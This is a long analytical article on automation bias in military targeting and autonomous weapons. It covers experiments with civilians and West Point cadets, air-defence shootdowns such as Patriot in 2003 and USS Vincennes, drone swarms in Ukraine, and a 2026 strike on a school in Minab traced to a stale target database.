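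Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. The results roughly fit. With other characteristics held constant, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with more background and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident about what a machine can do, though the largest gap between groups was a modest nine percentage points. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both AI quiz questions fully correctly.

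The curve shows how often people changed their minds, but not how often they were wrong to do so, since some of the advice was correct. Many participants needed that advice. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who can barely do the task and gets advice from an extensively tested AI has a good reason to defer to it.

Whether the advice came from a human or an AI mattered less than how it was described. People followed a well-trained human analyst most often, but they preferred a half-trained AI to a half-trained human. The public may assume that even unfinished software is better than a novice. If soldiers think the same way, calling a system experimental will not make them as careful as its developers might hope.

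### Are officer cadets harder to mislead?

Most people who review targets have military training, and Kahn and colleagues tested whether it helps. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the five easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to identify the aircraft and so to recognize wrong advice.

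The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages count every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct and could not mislead anyone. A second analysis used only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The rates were then 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). These rates are about twice the first pair because about half of the advice was wrong. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

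This is good news for armed forces, and it fits the cadets' other answers. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about the uses of AI but less likely to believe it is more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Among the young civilians, the description made almost no difference.

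The study also reports that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The counts do not support this. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The study counted 516, so it seems to have included nearly all the rounds in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly chose "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

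About half the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. It is much more plausible that most people already had the right answer than that they rejected good advice nine times out of ten. The experiment probably provides little evidence of how common algorithm aversion is.

The same way of counting also affects the figures for wrong advice, where it probably understates the cadets' advantage. People whose first answer was the same wrong answer the AI then gave had no reason to switch, so they were counted as having resisted the advice. This probably happened more often among civilians, because they got only 52% of their practice aircraft right, compared with 77% for the cadets.

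Those practice scores also suggest a simpler explanation, that the cadets succeeded because they were better at recognising aircraft and so needed less help. A gap remains in the analysis that adjusts for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill. If skill is the explanation, the lesson for armed forces is to choose reviewers who can do the job without the software, and to keep them in practice.

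Several other differences between the groups could have contributed. All the cadets were American, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the adjusted analysis does not account for that. The civilians took the survey in 2022, and AI tools became much more familiar over the next three years. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. But the gap makes it harder to attribute the difference in results to West Point's training, and knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for the other factors.

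The cadets were volunteers too. The course director invited 529 of them and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks, so more conscientious cadets may have been more likely to reply. They had not yet served as officers, and each judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. The experiment could not measure omission errors because cadets had no chance to revise their answers when the adviser gave no advice.

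### Why rare errors are the hardest to see

In the aircraft experiments, about half of the recommendations were wrong. A military would soon stop using targeting software with that error rate. A reviewer is more likely to face one wrong proposal in ten, or in a hundred, and laboratory work suggests that people are worse at finding errors when errors are rarer.

One reason is declining vigilance. People who watch for brief, rare signals tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments usually involve signals that vanish, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Declining vigilance is therefore probably a greater danger for a crew supervising an autonomous weapon on a live display than for an analyst reading a file. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in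 *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cite evidence that vigilance may not decline at all in people reading real mammograms, perhaps because they know a patient's life could depend on their work.

Analysts who review files have a different problem, called the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target object, in a task similar to checking X-rays of luggage. People missed the object 7% of the time when it was in half the images, 16% when it was in 10% of them, and 30% when it was in 1%, even though it was equally visible in each case.

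Kunar and colleagues describe two changes in behaviour that explain most of these misses. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they say that something is there. Their eyesight and their ability to tell a target from clutter stay the same. Some misses are slips, in which a person used to pressing "no" does so a moment before noticing the object. To account for these, Kunar and colleagues let participants take back their previous answer.

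Giving up a search early is a bad habit for a reviewer of air strikes, because missing a school does just as much harm when schools become rarer on the list. It is sensible for most other searches, such as looking for your keys in a drawer you have checked a hundred times without finding them.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped cancer cases into the normal work of specialists who read mammograms, and the specialists missed 30% of them. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, they missed only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport security officers are susceptible too, and that the effect has been hard to reduce. Kunar and colleagues report that slowing people down did little to help.

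Reviewers seem more likely to miss a type of error if that type is rare, even when errors overall are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of people playing a game in which they searched luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. If a tenth of a machine's proposals were wrong, reviewers might get good at spotting the usual mistakes, such as tractors labelled as tanks, but they could still miss a school listed as a barracks if that happened once in a thousand files.

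Consistently accurate machines are harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People seem to check more when the machine occasionally performs badly. This creates a paradox of accuracy, in which improving the machine makes the person less useful as a check on it.

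### A better machine and a less useful reviewer

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 proposals from three machines of different quality if reviewers missed wrong targets as often as Wolfe's participants missed objects.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals | Share the reviewer misses | Wrongful strikes the reviewer stops | Wrongful strikes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
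| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

The most accurate machine produces the fewest wrongful strikes, even though its reviewer is the least attentive. When the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer has a tenth as many errors to catch, while the share they miss less than doubles. Less careful review can outweigh the gain from a better machine only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

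However, only about one review in 143 prevents a wrongful strike with the 1% machine, compared with about one in 12 with the 10% machine. A commander could conclude from that record that the reviews are a waste of time, even though they still cut wrongful strikes from 10 to 3.

The result also depends on the number of targets staying the same. If the force uses its better machine to propose 10,000 targets, 100 will be wrong and 30 of those will get through, nearly twice as many as with the worse machine and 1,000 targets. The break-even point is a little over 5,300 targets. Armed forces have often wanted this software to strike more targets, so the larger number is realistic.

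Wolfe's miss rates probably understate how often reviewers would miss a machine's errors. His participants were looking for an object that was visible in the picture, and no software had just told them that it wasn't there. A wrong target may look exactly like a right one. A better machine will also tend to eliminate the easy errors first, so the remaining errors may be both rarer and harder to see. If all 10 remaining errors came from records that the reviewer also relied on, the reviewer would stop none of them.

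Some reliance on machines is justified. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter. Its pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer flies that part better and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create "a false sense of security". But a bad launch is obvious within seconds, so engineers can find out how often the computer fails. Without that kind of feedback on its targeting software, an armed force may not know whether the software deserves the same trust.

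### How well do the results apply to combat?

Measured rates of automation bias vary widely. People followed wrong advice 65% of the time in Skitka's simulator, while the adjusted rates in the aircraft task were 18% for young civilians and 8% for cadets. Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the spread. Skitka's students were busy with a joystick, and the aid usually gave its advice before they had formed an opinion. In the aircraft task, people answered before seeing the advice, so they already had a judgment of their own to defend. Answering first did not protect Holbrook's participants, however, who had only a shaky memory to rely on.

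People who review targets proposed by software are usually in a situation closer to that of Skitka's students. They react to the software's proposals, often with other work waiting, and may have seen the same software be right nearly every time for months. Both the competing work and the software's record should produce more automation bias than the cadets showed, so their 8.3% is not a good estimate of the share of wrong targets that officers would approve in a war.

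According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that some explanations of an AI's advice make misplaced trust worse. This can happen when the explanation is too simple or takes too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. So people supervising an AI may accept a recommendation because it came with reasons, whether or not they examined them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* argues that people defer partly to save effort and partly because they think AI is trustworthy. These causes call for different remedies, since extra time might help someone who is saving effort but would do less for someone who believes the machine knows better.

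In that article's experiments, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI also kept making its characteristic errors after they lost the help, and extended them to ambiguous images. A second analyst who checks targets without the software may therefore still make the same mistakes as the first, if the second analyst learned the job by using it.

Experience does not clearly protect people from trusting a machine too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gave them wrong advice, though the less experienced ones followed it more. But Mosier found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Experienced people may be better at recognising bad advice but also more used to a machine alerting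 them when something is wrong.

Among studies of military people, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came closest to working conditions. For three months, 62 American cadets took part in command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped to validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives on a five-point scale, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

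After the cadets had chosen, the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer. The share was 49% among cadets advised by a robot and 48% among those advised by a human, so the cadets showed no sign of giving a machine's moral advice special weight. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense, and 28 of the 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended up with their original answer.

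The dilemma had no correct answer, so these cadets were not making errors in the way Skitka's students were. The study also had no comparison group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the shifts after the first advice were overwhelmingly in the direction the assistant recommended. A reviewer is supposed to contribute moral judgment as well as a second look at the evidence, and here a few lines of text were enough to change that judgment in about half the cadets, even after months of practice with the adviser.

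Real stakes could make reviewers more careful. Kunar and colleagues found that people with no medical training missed fewer cancers when the instructions stressed the task's medical importance. Real reviewers also have colleagues, legal duties and sometimes a live picture of the target, but they may be tired or frightened, and their commanders may want the strike. None of these experiments tested serving officers under pressure to approve hundreds of proposals from a system that was nearly always right.

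## Supervising weapons that fire unless someone stops them

An autonomous weapon under human supervision attacks unless its crew vetoes the attack in time. Targeting software only recommends strikes, so if an analyst ignores a recommendation, the strike doesn't happen unless someone else approves it. Air-defence systems have let crews supervise by veto for decades, and their accidents are the best evidence of how this works in combat.

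### The time budget for a veto

To stop a wrongful attack, a supervisor has to notice that the weapon has chosen a target, understand what the target is, decide whether to stop the attack, and act, usually by pressing a button. The veto works only if:

**time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act**

A supervisor may have only seconds to stop the weapon from firing. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems. Several of the short-range ones, which protect ships and bases, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing on it in automatic mode. Russia's Tor-M1 can take as little as eight seconds.

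Suppose a system fires eight seconds after it detects an object. The supervisor takes two seconds to notice the new symbol, four to check the object's speed, height and identity signal, two to decide and one to press the button. That adds up to nine seconds, so the veto comes a second too late. Gunfire cannot be recalled, but if the system fires a missile that the crew can abort during a ten-second flight, the same supervisor has time to spare.

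The time needed for each step varies most for understanding. Reading a speed off the screen takes seconds, but asking another unit whether it has an aircraft in the area might take two minutes. With a one-minute window, the operator would have time to stop the weapon but would have to decide before the other unit answered. Several targets at once make this worse, since an operator who needs nine seconds for each would need 27 seconds for three.

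The American advocacy group ARI proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. It cites research, including a study of drivers, suggesting that people can barely grasp a situation in under three seconds and keep improving until about seven. Five seconds would not be enough for the supervisor in the example. The proposal also exempts time-critical defences, which leave the least time to decide. ARI presents the rule as a minimum condition for oversight, not a guarantee of it.

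### What happens when nobody decides

If the supervisor runs out of time to decide, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, but a weapon that the crew can only veto goes ahead with the attack.

Suppose a system labels 100 objects as incoming missiles, but 10 of them are friendly aircraft. The crew always judges correctly, but has time to judge only half of the friendly aircraft and half of the other objects.

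| Invented case | Missiles attacked | Missiles not attacked | Friendly aircraft attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew must approve | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Crew can veto | 90 | 0 | 5 |

Neither requiring approval nor relying on a veto is always safer. A commander whose city is under heavy missile attack may prefer the veto, while one with many friendly aircraft in the air probably should not. When the target may be a civilian, approval fits the law of war better. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but a weapon that fires unless vetoed attacks even if its supervisor is still in doubt.

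The default may also affect who is held responsible for a mistake. The lawyer Coco (2023) warns in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that operators who trusted a machine too much may lack the mental state that a war crime requires. If so, fear of punishment is less likely to make supervisors careful.

A rule requiring approval before firing protects people only if operators hold fire when they cannot reach anyone. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq, the operator of an Iranian Tor-M1 saw what he reportedly took for a cruise missile. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts relay, he tried to get permission to fire, but jamming or heavy network traffic kept him from getting through. He had about ten seconds, and he fired without the required approval. The aircraft was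 a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, and all 176 people on board died.

### Sharkey's five levels of control

The roboticist Noel Sharkey has ranked the possible arrangements by how much they leave to people. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, lists five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
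3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Level 1 is his ideal. Decision-support systems usually operate at level 2 or 3, and the default changes between levels 3 and 4.

Sharkey rejects level 4 because a short time to veto leaves little room for anything but fast, automatic thinking. Someone thinking this way is likely to accept a target that a computer suggests, and will build a convincing story from the evidence in view without asking what is missing. In his example, an observer may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats.

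This objection is good when the supervisor has eight seconds to veto an attack, but weaker when they have ten minutes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopt Sharkey's scale but define level 4 by the supervisor's power to override the weapon and abort the attack, without mentioning limited time. They want rules that set the required level for each use of a weapon, based on factors such as where it will operate and how it will do its task. That seems more workable than requiring one level for every use, since the sky around the same missile battery can be empty one day and crowded the next.

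### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), an American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, was coming directly at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile in self-defence. It killed both men in the second Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

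Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado partly by its flight path. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base fitted them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Other safeguards had also failed. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. The inquiry found that seeing that traffic would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

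The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The crews had practised on generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training, according to a book by Scharre that Bode and Watts quote. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

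The crew launched this missile themselves, so the Tornado would have been spared if they had done nothing. But requiring a person to fire helps only if that person hesitates, and the army had trained this crew not to. They also believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting must have seemed more dangerous than firing. ARI says they had less than ten seconds, which would have left almost no chance of deciding well, but the inquiry's figure of about a minute is more reliable. A minute was enough time to decide to hold fire, though perhaps not to identify the object.

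The second shootdown followed an attempt to prevent another accident. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks the commanders wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, radar interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own sensor, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

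The standby rule had turned the veto into a form of approval, but the order that gave this approval sounded like an order to prepare. The officer either did not know that the order allowed the system to fire or forgot it under pressure. An army board recommended reprimanding him because he could still have aborted the missile after launch and did not. Hawley considers this unfair and a product of hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns did what the army had trained them to do.

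The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly and that air-defence units shared too little information. It also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas this war had brought 9 missiles and 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 of those flights, but these two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The board recommended giving operators more control.

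The board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Hawley traces the accidents to the army's confidence after the 1991 Gulf War, when it used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The army then assigned less experienced crews to Patriot and gave them less training, although he warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

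After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask for permission. Hawley says it was lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot down.

### How the Navy used a similar system

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, has much the same manual and automatic modes as Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the research centre CSET, argues that the Army and Navy nevertheless taught their crews to treat the systems very differently.

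| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of fighting | Automatic engagement, under 2002 guidance | Decisions by the crew |
| Identifying a contact | Crews trusted the system's classification | Several trained sailors take part and can do it by hand even in automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills | Warnings that equipment fails, and constant practice |

The comparison suggests that Patriot crews trusted their machine partly because of choices the Army made. It does not show that the Navy's approach causes fewer accidents, because the study gives no accident rates and the two systems work in different surroundings.

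Navy doctrine is also less cautious than the contrast implies. Under a 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, crews should recognize that a contact's failure to answer may be an equipment fault and get as many aircraft as possible to check it. But if time is short, they must assume the contact is an enemy. A crew with a minute to decide about a Tornado that did not answer might have fired under that rule too.

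### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, although Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The previous year, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose captain had watched the jet approach without firing. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot. The Vincennes sent the airliner several warnings and got no answer, but the pilot was probably not listening on those channels.

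The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. Four minutes was ample time to press a button, but the crew formed a mistaken picture of what was happening. During those minutes, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number to match the one another ship was using, and the captain did not know. The old number now belonged to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, which may explain why someone reported a descent. A senior officer could have checked the altitude on his own display, but did not.

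A second American ship, the USS Sides, had the same radar data through a link between the ships' computers, and its crew used it to reach a better judgment. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. Specialists on the Sides recognised the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had also identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Pentagon's investigation, which Bode and Watts cite, Aegis could not determine aircraft types, so people had to do it. The accounts agree about the height, and that alone shows that the crew added an error the machine had not made. The formula for errors that get through counts only the machine's wrong proposals, so it leaves out such mistakes.

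Kahn and colleagues treat the case as evidence that people can misread a machine even after learning to be sceptical of it. That is plausible, but the training manual they quote appeared three years after the shootdown and may reflect lessons from it. Bode and Watts put more weight on how people and the system worked together. Aegis renumbered the track in a way that confused its users, and some senior crew members were reportedly uncomfortable with its computers. The Navy later redesigned the displays, so it evidently did not blame only the crew.

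### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has brought autonomous functions to much cheaper weapons. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone detects and destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each attack. Full autonomy remains rare, and software more often helps a drone navigate through jamming or guides it over the last stretch to its target.

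A drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot picked out is not an autonomous weapon, but if jamming cuts the video link, the pilot can no longer call off the strike. The pilot therefore has to be right when handing over control and, unlike the F-15E crew that turned its weapon away from a church in 1999, can't divert the drone if a civilian car pulls up beside the vehicle ten seconds later.

Ukraine has strong reasons to accept that risk. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and many frontline units have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants to remove drone operators from the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually by making drones fully autonomous.

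A shortage of operators is another reason to have one person supervise many drones. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's ambassador to Britain, expects AI to control large swarms in the near future. Supervision could break down quickly as drones are added. Suppose each drone begins an attack at a random moment, once every two minutes on average, and the supervisor needs nine seconds to check each attack. With two drones, the chance that the second will begin an attack while the supervisor is checking the first is about 7%. With ten drones, the chance that at least one other will do so is about 49%.

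Drones that waited for approval would sometimes hover or miss their chance to attack. If they attacked unless someone stopped them, some attacks would go ahead without anyone checking them, although the force could still say that a person was supervising the swarm.

### Is slow review a military disadvantage?

A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human review becomes a "structural disadvantage" as well as a safeguard when an enemy lets machines make every decision, because the enemy will then act far faster than forces that wait for a person. The article adds that a reviewer who approves everything causes delay without making anyone safer. It recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until the review is genuine, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly.

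The second part of the argument is hard to dispute, but the first depends on the task. Seconds matter when two weapons are shooting at each other, but rarely in a planned strike on a bridge or a depot. The article's figures come from cyber security, where the average time from when a software flaw is disclosed to when an attack first exploits it fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026. The article gives no comparable figures for lethal weapons and does not call for a rush to make them fully autonomous.

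### Why few people object to machine-speed missile defence

The case for giving people only a veto is strongest when the target is an incoming missile, shell or drone. These targets arrive quickly, sometimes in large numbers, and have nobody on board. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks because operators could not keep up if they had to approve every shot. He warns that a crew can also trust a machine too little and stop it from firing when it should. The Cipher Brief's report on Ukraine similarly argues that waiting for approval during mass drone attacks could lead to more civilian and military deaths. American policy allows supervised autonomous weapons for defense against such attacks.

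The argument depends on almost everything the weapon might attack being hostile. That is much closer to the truth for an interceptor over Ukraine today, where the government has closed the airspace to civilian flights, than it was for Patriot in 2003. It was not true over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, when airliners still crossed the war zone and a Buk air-defence missile killed 298 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. When the time for a veto is short, a commander can reduce the risk more by keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of the weapon's area than by asking the supervisor to think faster.

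Bode and Watts worry that decades of accepting such defences have led governments to regard a very small human role as adequate control. This becomes dangerous if an army cites missile defence as a precedent for weapons that attack vehicles or people on the ground. An operator can rarely tell in eight seconds whether a pickup truck is carrying soldiers or a family, whereas a missile approaching a ship at high speed is hard to mistake for anything harmless.

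## The Minab school strike and the problem of shared data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, with pupils inside. An air-defence crew may have only seconds to identify what is on its radar, but the Americans who chose targets for the war had years to examine the school because the building never moved. Most of the evidence points to an old military record that still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The people who were supposed to check the target seem to have relied on the same record.

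The missile hit the building it was aimed at. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the IRGC compound next door, the nearest about 74 metres away. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, relates that a UN fact-finding mission also concluded that American forces had aimed at the school building. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* found no sign that anyone who handled the target knew it was a school. Human review could have caught a wrong entry on a target list, though it can't catch a missile that goes astray.

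### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) attributes the lowest to Iranian authorities, whose count includes 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. The UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Just Security reports at least 165. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from March, cites an Iranian state media count of at least 175. Iranian state media later gave the highest toll, 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

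EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) mentions a separate UN communication from July that cites at least 168 deaths in all, so the figure of 168 children may be a count of everyone killed. Amnesty could not verify the number of dead, partly because Iran had shut down the internet. The UN mission's figure of 157 is probably the most reliable, since it comes from outside investigators and nearly matches the Iranian authorities' count.

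### A record that used to be correct

A satellite image from October 2013 shows the building inside the walls of the IRGC compound. One of Amnesty's contacts said it had been the compound's command headquarters. By October 2016, new walls separated it from the base and it had three gates of its own. Images from 2017 and 2018 show paint on the walls and grounds like that of other schools in the area. Amnesty could not establish when the building became a school, but the change made a previously correct entry in an American database wrong, though nobody had edited it.

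The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains that database, which holds thousands of possible targets. Each entry is assigned to an agency that is supposed to keep it current. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that this entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

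A database like this becomes less accurate even if nobody makes a new mistake. Suppose each military building has a 1% chance per year of passing into civilian use. An entry that nobody has updated for 10 years then has nearly a 10% chance of being wrong, and after 20 years the chance is about 18%. The 1% is invented, and the true rate probably differs a lot between a missile silo and an office block on the edge of a town.

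### The analyst's note and the warnings about old data

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the Minab site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Senator Kaine (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter why the department had ignored the analyst's concerns, but according to the Los Angeles Times, the people choosing targets never saw the note.

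Other reviews of the entry did take place. Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", and The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, the picture dated from about 2019 and should have shown the wall and the painted playground. A reviewer might have found the error in that picture, but only if they had some doubt about the label.

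The clearest report of people deliberately skipping a check came from CNN in July. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

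According to CNN's sources, the warnings were about the age of the information and did not identify the building as a school. On this account, the commanders knew that some of their information might be wrong, but not that they were aiming at children.

They probably had time to check again. If all 1,000 of the first day's targets had carried a warning and each had taken two hours to re-examine, the work would have taken 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building their target lists. A re-check would have added a lot to that work, but these were mostly planned targets, and fixed buildings would have stayed in place while analysts ordered new photographs.

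### Did anyone vet the target?

Target vetting is meant to catch this kind of error. According to The Intercept (2026), proper vetting means corroborating the target with other intelligence and examining the site and the civilians around it in as close to real time as possible. Vetting is optional under American doctrine, and it is unclear whether Central Command requested it for the targets in Iran. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But three people who know the military's vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation.

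According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers would normally also have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether they did. An obvious weakness of this process is that the comparison that would reveal a change happens only after a person already suspects one.

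### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might also have caught the error. After a 2019 law required the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, the Biden administration set up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. Its teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military sites, listed schools and religious buildings to avoid, and advised on where civilians were concentrated. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth cut these teams by 90%. According to a letter from Rep. Crow's office (2026), Central Command's team reportedly shrank from more than ten people to one, and a supporting centre required by Congress went from over thirty to seven.

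Bloomberg published an investigation in September, based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, Bloomberg's investigation found that no civilian-harm specialist had assessed the Minab site before the strike.

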